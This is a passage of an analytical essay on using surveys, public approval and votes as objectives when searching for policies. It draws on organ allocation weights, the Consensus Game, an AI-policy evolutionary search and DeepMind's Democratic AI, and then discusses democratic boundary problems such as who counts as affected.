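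The new policy does better than the existing rules on five of the six objectives, so most people would prefer its simulated results, whatever exact weights they give the objectives. Better sampling would hardly change that, but it would matter a great deal for deciding how far hearts should travel or how strongly to favour hard-to-match patients. The researchers computed only one policy, so the participant who cared most about those patients can't see what a policy designed for them would have achieved, or how much worse off it would have left others.

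The merged weights imply that one extra life year per heart is worth about 540 extra miles of travel. A heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, and according to the paper, longer journeys raise the risk of wasted organs or failed transplants. Participants may have given distance a low weight because they didn't know this and thought of miles only as fuel and flight time.

### The public exercise behind the lung score

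The United States had already used a survey to help set the weights in the composite score that has ranked lung transplant candidates since March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national allocation rules, developed the score to replace a system that sorted patients into classes by distance, blood type and age. Under the old rules, a patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a much less urgent patient at 249.

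In the summer of 2020, OPTN invited anyone interested to compare six factors in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). This method, the analytic hierarchy process, turns the ratings into weights. If someone rates being under 18 as twice as important as urgency and six times as important as distance, and urgency as three times as important as distance, the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

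*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part, spending eight minutes on average. Transplant hospital staff made up 44 per cent, patients (including families and donors) 31 per cent, and staff of the organisations that recover and place organs 9 per cent. Only 5 per cent, or about ten people, came from the general public. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020), about two-thirds of the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives, and only 17 per cent were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many lived around Washington DC, because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

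The groups differed most clearly on how to balance urgency against survival after the transplant. The lung committee, made up mostly of doctors, had done the same exercise.

| | Urgency | Survival after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Previous lung score | 67% | 33% |
| Lung committee | 75% | 25% |
| Transplant hospital staff | 56% | 44% |
| General public | 36% | 64% |

Hospital staff were the only group to rank urgency first among the six factors. Patients disagreed among themselves, with some extreme ratings on each side. The people who place organs cared more about efficient placement than any other group did. They also ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or next to last.

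Alcorn gives the overall results in two ways. Counting every participant equally favours hospital staff, who were the largest group. Counting the six groups equally gives each member of the public about nine times the influence of each hospital worker. He reminds the committee that the exercise is "not a public opinion survey" and that committee members should also read the comments.

This was good advice, because the comments revealed a flaw in the question. It defined survival as living for one year after the transplant, and several people objected that nobody has a lung transplant for the sake of one year. "My vote would be different for longer-term outcomes," one wrote. Partly because of these comments, the committee later switched to five-year survival, a change the ratings alone could not have prompted.

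### Who set the lung weights

The committee discussed the results, took the exercise again, and then chose sets of weights to simulate. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes two of the first four sets as closest to the exercise's results. But slides in *Lung Transplantation Committee* (OPTN, 2021) show that one of these two sets almost exactly matched the committee's own second answers, and that the other differed from that set only in giving equal weight to urgency and survival.

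MIT researchers, following earlier work by Dimitris Bertsimas and others on kidneys and livers, used optimisation to show the committee what it would gain or lose by changing each weight. For example, raising the priority for children above 30 per cent did not benefit children any further. The committee kept the weight on placement efficiency at 10 per cent because, according to the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), this weight gave the smallest differences between regions, and higher weights led to more deaths. After public comment, OPTN's board approved the score in December 2021.

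| Factor | Community, groups counted equally | Committee's second answers | Score from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18% | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 31% | 20% |
| Hard to match | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Past living donor | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The final score is closer overall to the community's weights than to the committee's, and it gives urgency and survival equal weight, as the community did. The exercise therefore seems to have had some influence, although its results were not binding. It is harder to say whether patients had any influence of their own, because the community's figures also include four groups of professionals.

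Zilberstein and colleagues reasonably object that this exercise asked about means. Participants could not know how many deaths would follow from giving urgency a weight of 18 per cent rather than 25. The committee needed simulations to find out, and it changed its weights as it learned. But some people care about the rule itself. Several commenters thought that living organ donors deserve priority if they later need an organ, whatever the effect on average results. None of the heart study's six objectives can represent that view.

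### The lung score in use

*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation bridge to transplant*, a paper on critically ill lung patients, cites evidence that the new score has shortened waits and reduced deaths on the waiting list. OPTN had to adjust the score within months, in September 2023, to improve access for patients with blood type O.

A larger problem was that organs increasingly went to patients outside the order set by the score. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) says that in October 2025 the federal agency overseeing transplants found that this rise correlated with the introduction of the score. The correlation doesn't show that the score caused the rise, but the board thought the new system had made placement too complicated. In November 2025 the board raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent as an emergency measure and cut all other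 weights in proportion.

The community had ranked this factor lowest in 2020. The people who have to place the organs gave it more weight than any other group did, and one comment in the exercise warned that added administrative work would strain the smaller placement organisations. Their high rating may have been partly a prediction about what would work, but in an average it counts as one more preference, with a small share of the total.

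The same could happen with hearts, since the new policy sends them further than the existing rules do and its merged function gives distance only 4 per cent of the weight. Zilberstein and colleagues don't describe simulating what happens if staff pass over the patient the policy selects.

The American Society of Transplantation foresaw part of the problem with lungs when it asked, in its comments on the 2021 proposal, whether later changes to the weights would go through public comment or some other route (AST, 2021). The emergency change took effect in May 2026, before public comment, and the board's resolution allowed up to six months after that to submit it for comment. The change expires after a year unless the board adopts or replaces it.

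## Public approval and majority vote as the objective

The heart and lung surveys asked people how much various results should count. Some researchers go further and treat approval as a result in its own right, so a policy scores better if people like it. Developers then have less need to guess what people want, and officials are more likely to adopt a popular policy. But a majority can approve of a policy that badly harms a few people or later disappoints its supporters.

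### Ranking goals in the Consensus Game

The European CONSENSUS project ran from October 2013 to March 2016 and planned to make public opinion an objective alongside modelled effects. The project covered two policy areas, biofuels and transport networks, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. MLZ's *CONSENSUS* (2014), a record of the grant, lists the environmental group WWF, the charity Oxfam Italia and the European Union Road Federation among the partners.

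Tserpes (2015) explains in *CONSENSUS Project* that models could predict a policy's effects but not whether the public would accept it. The project considered analysing social media posts, which contain a lot of misinformation and bias, and asking people directly through an online "Consensus Game". The published experiment used the game.

Players ranked objectives, such as the cost of food or carbon dioxide emissions, instead of rating policies, which were too numerous and too technical. The program then showed them the policy that best fitted their ranking and up to two that fitted it less well, and they tried to pick out the best. They could earn points and badges and climb a scoreboard.

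Tserpes gives an example with four policies and three objectives, where higher numbers are better.

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Policy 3 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Policy 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Policy 2 dominates policy 4, so the front consists of policies 1, 2 and 3. If the public ranks objective 2 first, policy 3 wins. It would still win even if policy 2 scored 9.9 on that objective, because a ranking doesn't measure how much more one objective matters than another.

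Tserpes suggests that officials could add the public's ranking to the model as an extra objective or go straight to the policies it favours. He reports no search that did either. The extra objective would also have left the front unchanged if approval ran from 4 for the policy at the top of the public's list to 1 for the one at the bottom. Policy 4 would then beat policy 1 on approval, but policy 2 would still dominate policy 4. The front stays the same with any approval score calculated from the existing objectives, as long as doing better on them never lowers the score. Approval can bring new options onto the front only if it reflects something the other objectives leave out, such as whether people trust the agency in charge.

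In the experiment, 53 people played 241 times. For biofuels, the most popular ranking put carbon dioxide emissions and the cost of food joint first, ahead of forest land and biodiversity. For transport, the most popular ranking put users' convenience first and air pollution last.

These rankings are weak evidence of public opinion. The project recruited players through its own meetings, contacts, mailing lists and social media accounts, and at a conference in London. Four people played much more than the rest, apparently to climb the scoreboard. If every play counted, as Tserpes's account suggests, those four had much more influence than the other players. They may also have chosen some rankings to earn points.

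Tserpes concludes that the game fully succeeded in eliciting preferences but did not teach players much about policy. Players understood the ranking at once, but the second step became a puzzle about comparing charts. This failure also matters for the rankings, because a player who ranks air pollution last without seeing which road policies follow hasn't approved of those policies.

### Lay ratings in a score for AI policies

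*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search with approval in the fitness function. The search looked for ways to limit three harms from generative AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Each candidate is a set of actions, such as schools teaching digital literacy or news publishers checking every story. The 31 possible actions against manipulation can form more than two billion sets.

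The fitness of a set is

F = αM − βC + γD

where α, β and γ are weights, and the other terms are as follows.

- M is the reduction in harm. A language model rewrites three short stories about the harm as if the actions were law, then rates how severe and widespread the harm in each story seems. M is 0.65 times the fall in severity plus 0.35 times the fall in extent, averaged over the stories.
- C is the total cost of the actions. The four researchers rated each action from 1 (low) to 3 (high), or 4 if they thought it legally or technically impossible.
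- D is the public's rating, averaged over the actions in the set. An action's rating is its average priority, from 1 to 3, times people's average agreement with it, from 1 to 7.

The public ratings came from an earlier survey, described in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025). Forty people read the stories and proposed actions, and another 86 rated the actions. All lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers stress that the sample was not representative. The public had more influence here than in most of the other cases, because people supplied the options as well as judging them. But the researchers merged similar proposals and dropped most of those that a law could not carry out, such as families discussing the news together.

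### What equal weights select

Before applying the weights, the program puts harm reduction, cost and approval on a common scale by subtracting each one's average for 1,000 random sets of actions and dividing by its standard deviation. In this invented example, the first three columns of numbers are on that scale, and a negative cost means a set is cheaper than average.

| Set of actions | Harm reduction | Cost | Approval | F, equal weights | F, half the weight on harm | F, all the weight on harm |
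|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One popular action | −0.3 | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.53 | −0.30 |
| Three actions | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Eleven actions | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.80 |

Each weighting has a different winner. The single popular action wins when harm reduction, cost and approval have equal weight. The set of three wins when harm reduction gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. The set of eleven wins when only harm reduction counts.

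The real search followed a similar pattern. With equal weights, the best sets usually contained one action and lowered the average severity rating by 1.28 points on a five-point scale. With half the weight on harm reduction, they contained about five actions and lowered it by 1.58. With all the weight on harm reduction, they contained about eleven and lowered it by 1.76.

Equal weights favour very small sets partly because the formula averages approval but adds up costs. The most popular action against manipulation was for technology companies to be open about how they collect and use data, with a rating of 19.74 and a cost of 2. The second was for news publishers to be open about their use of AI, with a rating of 18.90 and a cost of 1. Choosing both instead of only the first lowers the average rating to 19.32 and raises the total cost to 3, so adding an action that people like almost as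 much worsens the set's score on both approval and cost. Barnett and colleagues used the average so that the search would not simply select every action, which is a reasonable aim, but nobody in the survey said they would prefer one action to two.

The common scale adds to this effect. Random sets usually contain several actions, so their average ratings don't differ much. For random sets of seven, a typical size in the group's trial run, the published ratings imply a standard deviation of about 0.85. The most popular action by itself would then be more than four standard deviations above the average, so approval has a lot of influence even when its weight is no larger than the others.

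Barnett and colleagues describe the equal-weight result as having the highest public rating, "i.e., acting most in the public interest", but they estimate that it reduces harm less than most of the alternatives. When they gave approval no weight and split the weight between harm and cost, the best sets had about three actions, lowered severity by 1.67 points, and still consisted of highly rated actions. People who rated each action separately might well have preferred such a set if they had compared it with the equal-weight result.

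The harm estimates also partly measure opinion. The group tuned the language model to match people's ratings of such stories, and its severity ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 on the test stories. The researchers state that this measures perceived harm. A law that sounds reassuring in a story could score well even if it would not work.

### Popular actions that divide people or threaten rights

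People in the 2025 survey disagreed strongly about some actions. The proposal that employers should not replace human jobs with AI had an average agreement of 5.08 out of 7, but the standard deviation was 2.23, which is large for that scale. Barnett and colleagues marked proposals like this as contentious so that policymakers would be cautious about them. The 2026 formula uses only the averages, so it would give the same agreement score to an action that everyone rates 5 and to one that two-thirds of people rate 7 and a third rate 1.

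Some popular actions could also threaten people's rights. Respondents' average agreement that the government should take legal action against news organisations that spread fake news was 5.8. The search could not choose this action when cost counted, because an action was forbidden if even one of the four researchers rated it impossible. The researchers considered government punishment of fake news incompatible with freedom of speech and of the press. This veto did not apply in the runs that gave cost no weight, and the best set in those runs contained at least one forbidden action 67 per cent of the time. The researchers recommend keeping the veto as a fixed constraint.

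The veto is a sensible protection for rights, but it gives a lot of power to whoever sits on the panel. For manipulation, it removed 9 of the 31 actions. One of these, having social media companies label AI-generated posts, was among the most popular, but the researchers thought it was technically impossible. They acknowledge that all four of them are white and come from Europe or the United States, and say a real panel should include policymakers, regulators and other relevant people. They also recommend representative samples and rules to protect minority preferences, and suggest future objectives such as limiting harm to the worst-off group. They have not yet tested these or tried the method with policymakers.

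### Votes as the training signal

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, made votes the whole objective in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They wanted to avoid choosing a goal on everyone's behalf, so they trained a program to divide money in a way that players would vote for.

Four people play ten rounds. In each round one player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. The researchers assigned these amounts at random. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players. The AI's rule competed with three others that correspond to well-known political positions.

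Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 4, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16.

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal shares | 4 | 4 |
| Libertarian | coins contributed | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | fraction of one's own coins contributed | 1.9 | 4.7 |

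The training method was reinforcement learning rather than evolution, so the program kept one neural network and repeatedly adjusted its weights in ways that should bring more votes.

1. The group recorded people playing the game and trained other networks to imitate them.
2. They gave these virtual players a voting formula. If a player's total payouts, divided by their endowment, are a under rule A and b under rule B, the probability of a vote for A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4(a − b))). In pilot games, this relative payout had been the best predictor of how people voted.
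3. The network divided the fund in thousands of simulated games against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other simple rules in simulation. After each batch, the program adjusted the network to increase the total expected vote.
4. New people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

The AI's rule mostly followed the liberal egalitarian one, but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It won the overall vote against every rival.

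| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| AI rule trained on perfectly self-interested players | 57% |
| Trained human referees, paid £2 per vote | 62% |

The result against the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how equal the starting endowments were. The AI's rule won about 65 per cent of the vote when everyone started equal, but only 47 per cent in the most unequal groups, which is not reliably different from a tie. The overall 55 per cent therefore depends partly on how many groups of each kind the researchers recruited. A country with very unequal incomes would resemble the groups where the AI's rule had no clear advantage.

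### When a minority can't withdraw

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority". Suppose that, over the whole game, rule A leaves each of three players one endowment better off than rule B would, and the fourth player five endowments worse off. By the voting formula, each of the three has an 80 per cent chance of voting for A, and the fourth has almost none. Rule A therefore gets about 60 per cent of the expected vote, although the fourth player loses more than the other three gain together. The fourth player's loss can lower the score by at most one vote, however much money is at stake.

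The researchers reply that the problem is less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the rich one, as in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, like those in law, but they don't test any.

The experiments show another reason the rich player did fairly well. When the endowments were unequal, the rule trained on self-interested players paid out mainly to the three poorer ones. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the fund shrank, which left everyone worse off. That rule lost the vote to the one trained on imitations of real people. The majority needed the rich player's coins, so a rule had to keep that player willing to contribute.

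Many minorities can't make a policy fail by withdrawing from it. Transplant patients can't do this to a pandemic policy, nor can herders to a land-use plan that would take their pasture. Success in this game doesn't show that a search for votes would treat such minorities well.

The players' vote also wasn't quite majority rule, although the paper calls it a majoritarian election. A rule's chance of being used for four more rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so people had no reason to vote strategically. One dissenter out of four had a 25 per cent chance of getting the rule they wanted, whereas in an ordinary vote the other three would always win.

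### Voting on ten rounds of experience

Nobody explained the rules to the players, so they learned how each one worked only by playing under it. Their votes had an advantage over the approval in principle that failed in Boston, because the players had already seen the effects on their earnings and their vote affected what they would earn next.

But most public policies can't be tried this way before a vote. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar work on auctions and taxes, but people can't try two tax systems for ten rounds each before choosing one. Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes choose differently when they read about the options instead of experiencing them, and they leave open how a description would have changed the votes. They also didn't tell players which referee was a machine, and think some might have preferred a human if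 they had known.

Ten rounds may be too few as well, because nothing that happens after the vote affects the score. If a rule pays every player 3 coins more than its rival before the vote and 8 coins less afterwards, it wins the vote and leaves everyone 5 coins worse off. A search for approval could therefore favour policies that people like but that don't serve them. There was little risk of this in the 2022 game, because players wanted money and received all of it within about half an hour. The harm from a pension or flood-defence policy can appear decades after people approve it.

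### A follow-up that maximised income

In their next study, the group stopped using votes as the objective. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) list vote-maximising among the simplifications of the earlier work. They say the new program maximises players' actual long-term welfare, which they define as the total amount players take home.

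The new game models a shared resource, such as a fishery. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units, and a manager decides how much to give each of four players in every round. Players keep as much as they like and return the rest, which grows by 40 per cent. Once the pool is empty, it stays empty. Giving everyone equal amounts usually emptied the pool, because players could keep everything and still get their share. Giving in proportion to what players returned shut some of them out permanently, because a player who received nothing had nothing to return.

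The AI manager shut out players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared the pool more equally when it was fuller. Players earned about 150 per cent more in total than under the proportional rule, and inequality was lower, although equality was not part of the objective.

The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that copied the main idea. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned, where w = (pool size / 200)²². About 10 per cent of the pool is divided equally when it holds 180 units, and about 57 per cent when it holds 195. In a later experiment, a retrained AI manager produced somewhat higher total earnings than this rule, but also more inequality. Players rated the simpler rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

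So the rule that produced the most income was not the one people liked best. Approval may still be a good guide, because players may reasonably have cared about equality, which the income objective ignored. The comparison also favoured the simpler rule, because the researchers explained to players how it worked but deliberately told those with the AI manager only that it aimed to let everyone make as much money as possible. Some of the difference in approval could come from that explanation.

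In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI manager and fell under the proportional rule. A vote after the first game would have come before much of this difference appeared.

Koster and colleagues believe that learning systems should inform policymakers without replacing them. The 2022 paper likewise rejects "AI government" and leaves it to elected representatives to put policies into practice. Its program was also given no memory of earlier rounds, partly so that people could understand its rule. These safeguards let an official notice and reject a policy that is popular for bad reasons, but they don't make the search less likely to produce one.

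Barnett and colleagues suggest keeping public approval out of the search. Experts first rule out impossible or unlawful actions. The program then optimizes only for harm reduction, experts estimate what the resulting options would cost, and the public votes on them. People would compare whole policies instead of rating actions one at a time, but they could choose only among the options the search produced.

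## Who has a claim to be counted

In the voting games, the researchers chose the players and gave each one vote. A government that wants to use votes, ratings or survey answers in a fitness function must first decide whose to count. This is Baum's question of standing, and political theorists have long discussed a version of it called the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on it, and so on without end.

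Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* includes Stockholm's local referendum on congestion charges among its everyday examples. Only city residents could vote, but many argued that suburban residents who regularly commuted to the centre should have had a vote too.

### Officials and experts

Unlike a survey respondent or a programmer, an elected minister can lose her job over a bad policy. She also has to weigh the policy against everything else the government does. Miller (2020) argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that democracy seems to need a fairly stable membership for its decisions to be coherent over time. An official who answers to the same voters on schools, hospitals and taxes can trade one against another, and the voters can judge the whole record.

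That claim has limits. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) links representation to participation only where the people represented can authorise their representative. An official therefore has much less authority to speak for children or foreigners than for voters. Voters can also hold an official accountable only for choices they can trace. Suppose a programmer gives every closure the same cost and a minister picks a policy from the resulting front. Voters who object to closed schools can remove the minister, but the equal costs will still be in the code. To be properly accountable, the minister would have to approve the weights as well as the final policy.

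The case for experts is that they foresee effects other people miss. Arrhenius describes the epistemic view of democracy, which holds that voting is valuable because it tends to produce correct answers. On this view, who should take part depends on who is more likely than chance to be right. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right only about 35 per cent of the time, and adding more people like them lowers that figure further.

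Expertise is a good reason to let epidemiologists build the predictor, because their claims about whether closing schools reduces infections can be checked against later records. It is a weaker reason to let them write the fitness function, because no record will show how many weeks of schooling a given fall in infections is worth. Setting the goal still takes some expert knowledge. Anyone deciding how much distance should count in allocating donor hearts, for example, needs to know that a long journey can ruin a heart. A transplant surgeon can tell them this beforehand and leave the decision to them.

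### People affected and people subject

Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have some influence over it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all", and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Its appeal is clearest when a decision's effects cross a border. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, all of which lies within 40 kilometres of it. Arrhenius notes that Danes had hardly any democratic influence over where the plant went, how Sweden maintained it or when it closed.

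Influence need not mean an equal vote. Many supporters of the principle want influence to grow with what a person has at stake. It can also take other forms, such as a right to speak at a hearing, a veto, or a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on a group. This flexibility answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius replies that her interest is so basic that she should have a veto, while the suitors' influence can be limited to things like sending her poems.

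The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who has to obey the authority that decides. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when she argued that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. Miller prefers it in most cases because enforceable laws shape a person's whole life and carry a risk of domination, and a vote gives some protection against that risk.

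The principles give different answers for some of the people in the earlier cases.

| Person | Affected? | Subject to the authority? | Can vote for those in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of a pupil in Boston | Heavily | Yes | Yes, if a citizen |
| Pupil aged 15 in Boston | Heavily | Yes | No |
| Boston taxpayer without children | Slightly, through the bus budget | Yes | Yes, if a citizen |
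| Egyptian farmer downstream of Ethiopia's dam | Possibly heavily | No | No |

Both principles are less tidy than the table suggests. Arrhenius points out that Swedish law binds him to wear a seat belt even if he never travels by car, since he would be liable if he travelled without one. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on earth, because anyone who went there and broke it could face prosecution. Miller answers that subjection should count only if it shapes a person's life. That seems right, but it moves the all-subjected principle closer to the all-affected one, because we must then ask how much a law affects someone. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that it might be best to treat the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case.

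Miller's most useful objection to the all-affected principle is that people with a stake in a decision are usually entitled to fair consideration, but only sometimes to help make it. Employees of a firm that bids for a government contract may have a lot to lose, but nobody thinks they should help award the contract.

An agency can give herders no part in choosing a policy and still include their loss of pasture as an objective in the fitness function. In one respect this protects them better than votes would. Miller warns that a minority may gain nothing from joining an electorate if the majority goes on voting as before. During the search, however, a policy that is best for the herders stays on the Pareto front however badly it does for others, unless another policy is equally good for the herders, no worse for anyone else and better for someone. The majority can still reject that policy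 when it makes the final choice, and the herders may disagree with the agency about what counts as a loss.

### Goodin's circle

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, argued in 2007 that we can't settle who is affected by a decision before it is made. Lagerspetz explains the argument with two options, one that would change only person A's situation and one that would change only person B's. If being affected means that the decision changes your situation, then A alone was entitled to decide if the first option wins, and B alone if the second wins. We would therefore have to know the decision to know who should have made it.

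Goodin's solution is to include everyone the decision could possibly affect. Because a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could have gone to almost anything else, this covers nearly everybody. He accepts that, ideally, nearly every person alive would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He concedes that this is impractical and asks which feasible arrangements come closest. Lagerspetz replies that we can't work that out from the principle. If the whole world can't vote on a dam, it doesn't follow that the nation is the next best group, ahead of the river valley.

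Arrhenius thinks the circle rests on a mistake about what "affected" means. Suppose policy 1 gives group X a benefit of 10 and makes group Y worse off by 10, while policy 2 gives X a benefit of 5 and doesn't change Y's situation. Y is affected even if policy 2 wins, because Y had 10 units at stake in the choice. On this definition, who is affected depends on the available options and not on which one wins, so we can list the people affected before anyone decides.

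This is a good reply for an ordinary decision, where the options are already known. In an evolutionary search, someone writes the fitness function before any candidates exist, and it determines which ones will survive. So the options depend on the fitness function, and the people affected depend on the options. But the fitness function was supposed to depend on the people affected, so Goodin's circle recurs one step earlier, when the fitness function is written.

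### What happens when the objectives reopen

The natural remedy is to run the search, see whom the candidate policies affect, and then let those people change the objectives. An invented example shows that this can work and how it can go wrong. Suppose a river authority evolves rules for releasing water, aiming to produce more electricity and reduce flood damage in the city. Its objectives leave out two villages, one upstream of the city and one downstream. The table shows four rules that the search could find.

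| Rule | Electricity | Damage in the city | Damage in the upper village | Damage in the lower village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 80 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| R | 75 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| S | 70 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

On the two original objectives, Q dominates R and S, so the first front contains P and Q. By Arrhenius's definition, the upper village has 8 units at stake in the choice between P and Q, while the lower village has nothing at stake because it suffers 3 units of damage either way. The authority therefore consults the upper village and caps that village's damage at 1 unit.

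The second search excludes Q and finds R, which produces almost as much electricity by flooding the lower village instead. Now the lower village has 7 units at stake, and the upper village seems to have none, because the cap has made its damage the same under every remaining option. If the authority counts only the people whom the current options affect, it will replace the upper village's cap with one for the lower village. Q will then come back, and the cycle could repeat forever.

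The authority can avoid this by never dropping a group once it has joined. With both caps in place, the third search finds P and S. Each new round either adds a group or ends the process, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of groups. The authority can also see that the protection gives up 10 units of electricity, the difference between Q and S. If it made village damage an objective instead of a cap, Q would stay on the front, and the authority could still see what was at stake for the upper village.

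Each round needs a new search, which would be quick for a problem like Boston's but take much more computing for one like the Red River's. An authority that can't run one could still test its finished policies against a new measure to find out who is in danger. Project Resilience already plans for the public to comment before the decision-maker chooses, and the people in the lower village could use that stage. They would need to know that a rule such as R exists. The simulation would also have to include their village, because otherwise the table would have no column for them, however many rounds were run.

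A search can only combine the actions on its list, whereas Goodin's widest conclusion assumes that any resource could go to any use. Before the first run, an authority could therefore go through the list, identify the groups each action could affect, and invite them to take part. Some would have nothing at stake, which would waste their time but do little harm if they only helped choose what to measure. But the list also has gaps, and groups could be missed because of them. The first Covid-19 system, for example, had no action for paying closed businesses, so candidate policies could not differ in what the owners received.

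Arrhenius suggests adjusting people's influence to the probability that they have something at stake. This is difficult in an evolutionary search because the probability that a candidate policy will flood a village depends partly on whether the fitness function counts the village.

Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, also defends the idea that only people who are actually affected matter, but he concludes that it supports a duty to justify decisions to them and does not settle who gets a vote. In an established state, he gives the vote to those subject to its authority. On this view, the river authority would owe a foreign village an explanation of why it chose R over S, with the damage figures, and would owe its own citizens a vote as well. This is practical, but the explanation would not protect the village from the flood.

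### Why counting more people can also be unfair

If the danger is leaving people out, counting everyone may seem safest, and Goodin argues that it does no harm. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people and another million also vote. If the million have nothing at stake and vote at random, they will split about evenly, and the 1,000 will decide the outcome.

The cancellation is less reliable than it sounds. A million random votes usually leave one side ahead by several hundred votes or more. The side most of the 1,000 favour would win about 84 per cent of the time if they all agreed, but only about 58 per cent if they split 600 to 400. And people with little at stake rarely vote at random. If each of the million is even 50.1 per cent likely to vote the other way, a unanimous 1,000 would lose about 84 per cent of the time.

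Lagerspetz makes the more basic objection that people vote out of trivial interests, mistakes and prejudices, so the affected group's control over its own life would depend on what the majority happens to feel. In an online survey about a land-use plan, for example, the slight preference of thousands of people who like forests could easily outweigh the interests of the few hundred families who farm the land.

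### Panels chosen by lot

A panel chosen by lot is an attempt to get informed views without leaving the choice to officials or to whoever turns up. An agency picks ordinary people at random, much as courts pick jurors. They hear from and question specialists and people with something at stake, discuss the question among themselves and make recommendations. Nearly all the surveys in the earlier cases relied on volunteers or on people the researchers could easily reach, which can bias the results. Random selection removes much of that bias, provided that the people chosen agree to come. Panel members also have far more time to study a question than someone who completes a survey in eight minutes.

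A lottery needs a list of names, though, so someone must first decide who has standing. A draw from Ethiopia's population would contain no Egyptian farmers. Small groups can also be left out by chance. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a random panel of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of its members. An agency can reserve places for such groups, but it then has to choose which groups qualify.

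A panel would do better to meet twice, once before the search to set the objectives and again to revise them after seeing a draft front. If it meets only before the search, it can only discuss goals in general, and if it meets only afterwards, it has to choose among policies evolved for someone else's goals. PASTEL's poor results on the road problem when all the questions came first also support a second meeting.

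The lung allocation project provides some evidence on whether discussion changes what people ask for, although the people involved were a committee mostly of doctors. The members gave ratings before and after they discussed the results of the public exercise. The table shows how they divided the weight between urgency and survival after a transplant, leaving the other factors aside.

| | Urgency | Survival after transplant |
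|---|---|---|
| Committee's first answers | 75% | 25% |
| Committee's second answers, after discussion | 69% | 31% |
| Final score, after simulations and public comment | 50% | 50% |
| Public exercise, with all groups counted equally | 49% | 51% |

The committee moved 6 percentage points towards the public exercise after discussing it. The weights moved another 19 points by the end of the process, by which time the committee had seen how different weights would affect patients. These figures can't establish that seeing consequences persuades people more than discussion does, because no comparison group answered twice without discussion. The committee also changed the definition of survival from one year to five, which is a good reason to weight survival more heavily, and the final score needed the approval of OPTN's board.

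People don't always learn from being shown the consequences of a policy. Players of the Consensus Game learned little about policy because they treated the charts of results as a puzzle. A panel might do better if someone explained the charts. An agency could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to three groups: one that answers at once, one that sees simulated results first, and one that sees the results and discusses them before answering.

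### Children, future people and people across the border

Some of the people with the most at stake can't take part. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, which leaves out those who have interests but are not agents. It proposes focusing less on who decides and more on the limits on what anyone may decide. A policy search can include such limits as constraints. For example, to protect children without needing their votes, a ministry could forbid any plan that closes primary schools for more than, say, six weeks a year.

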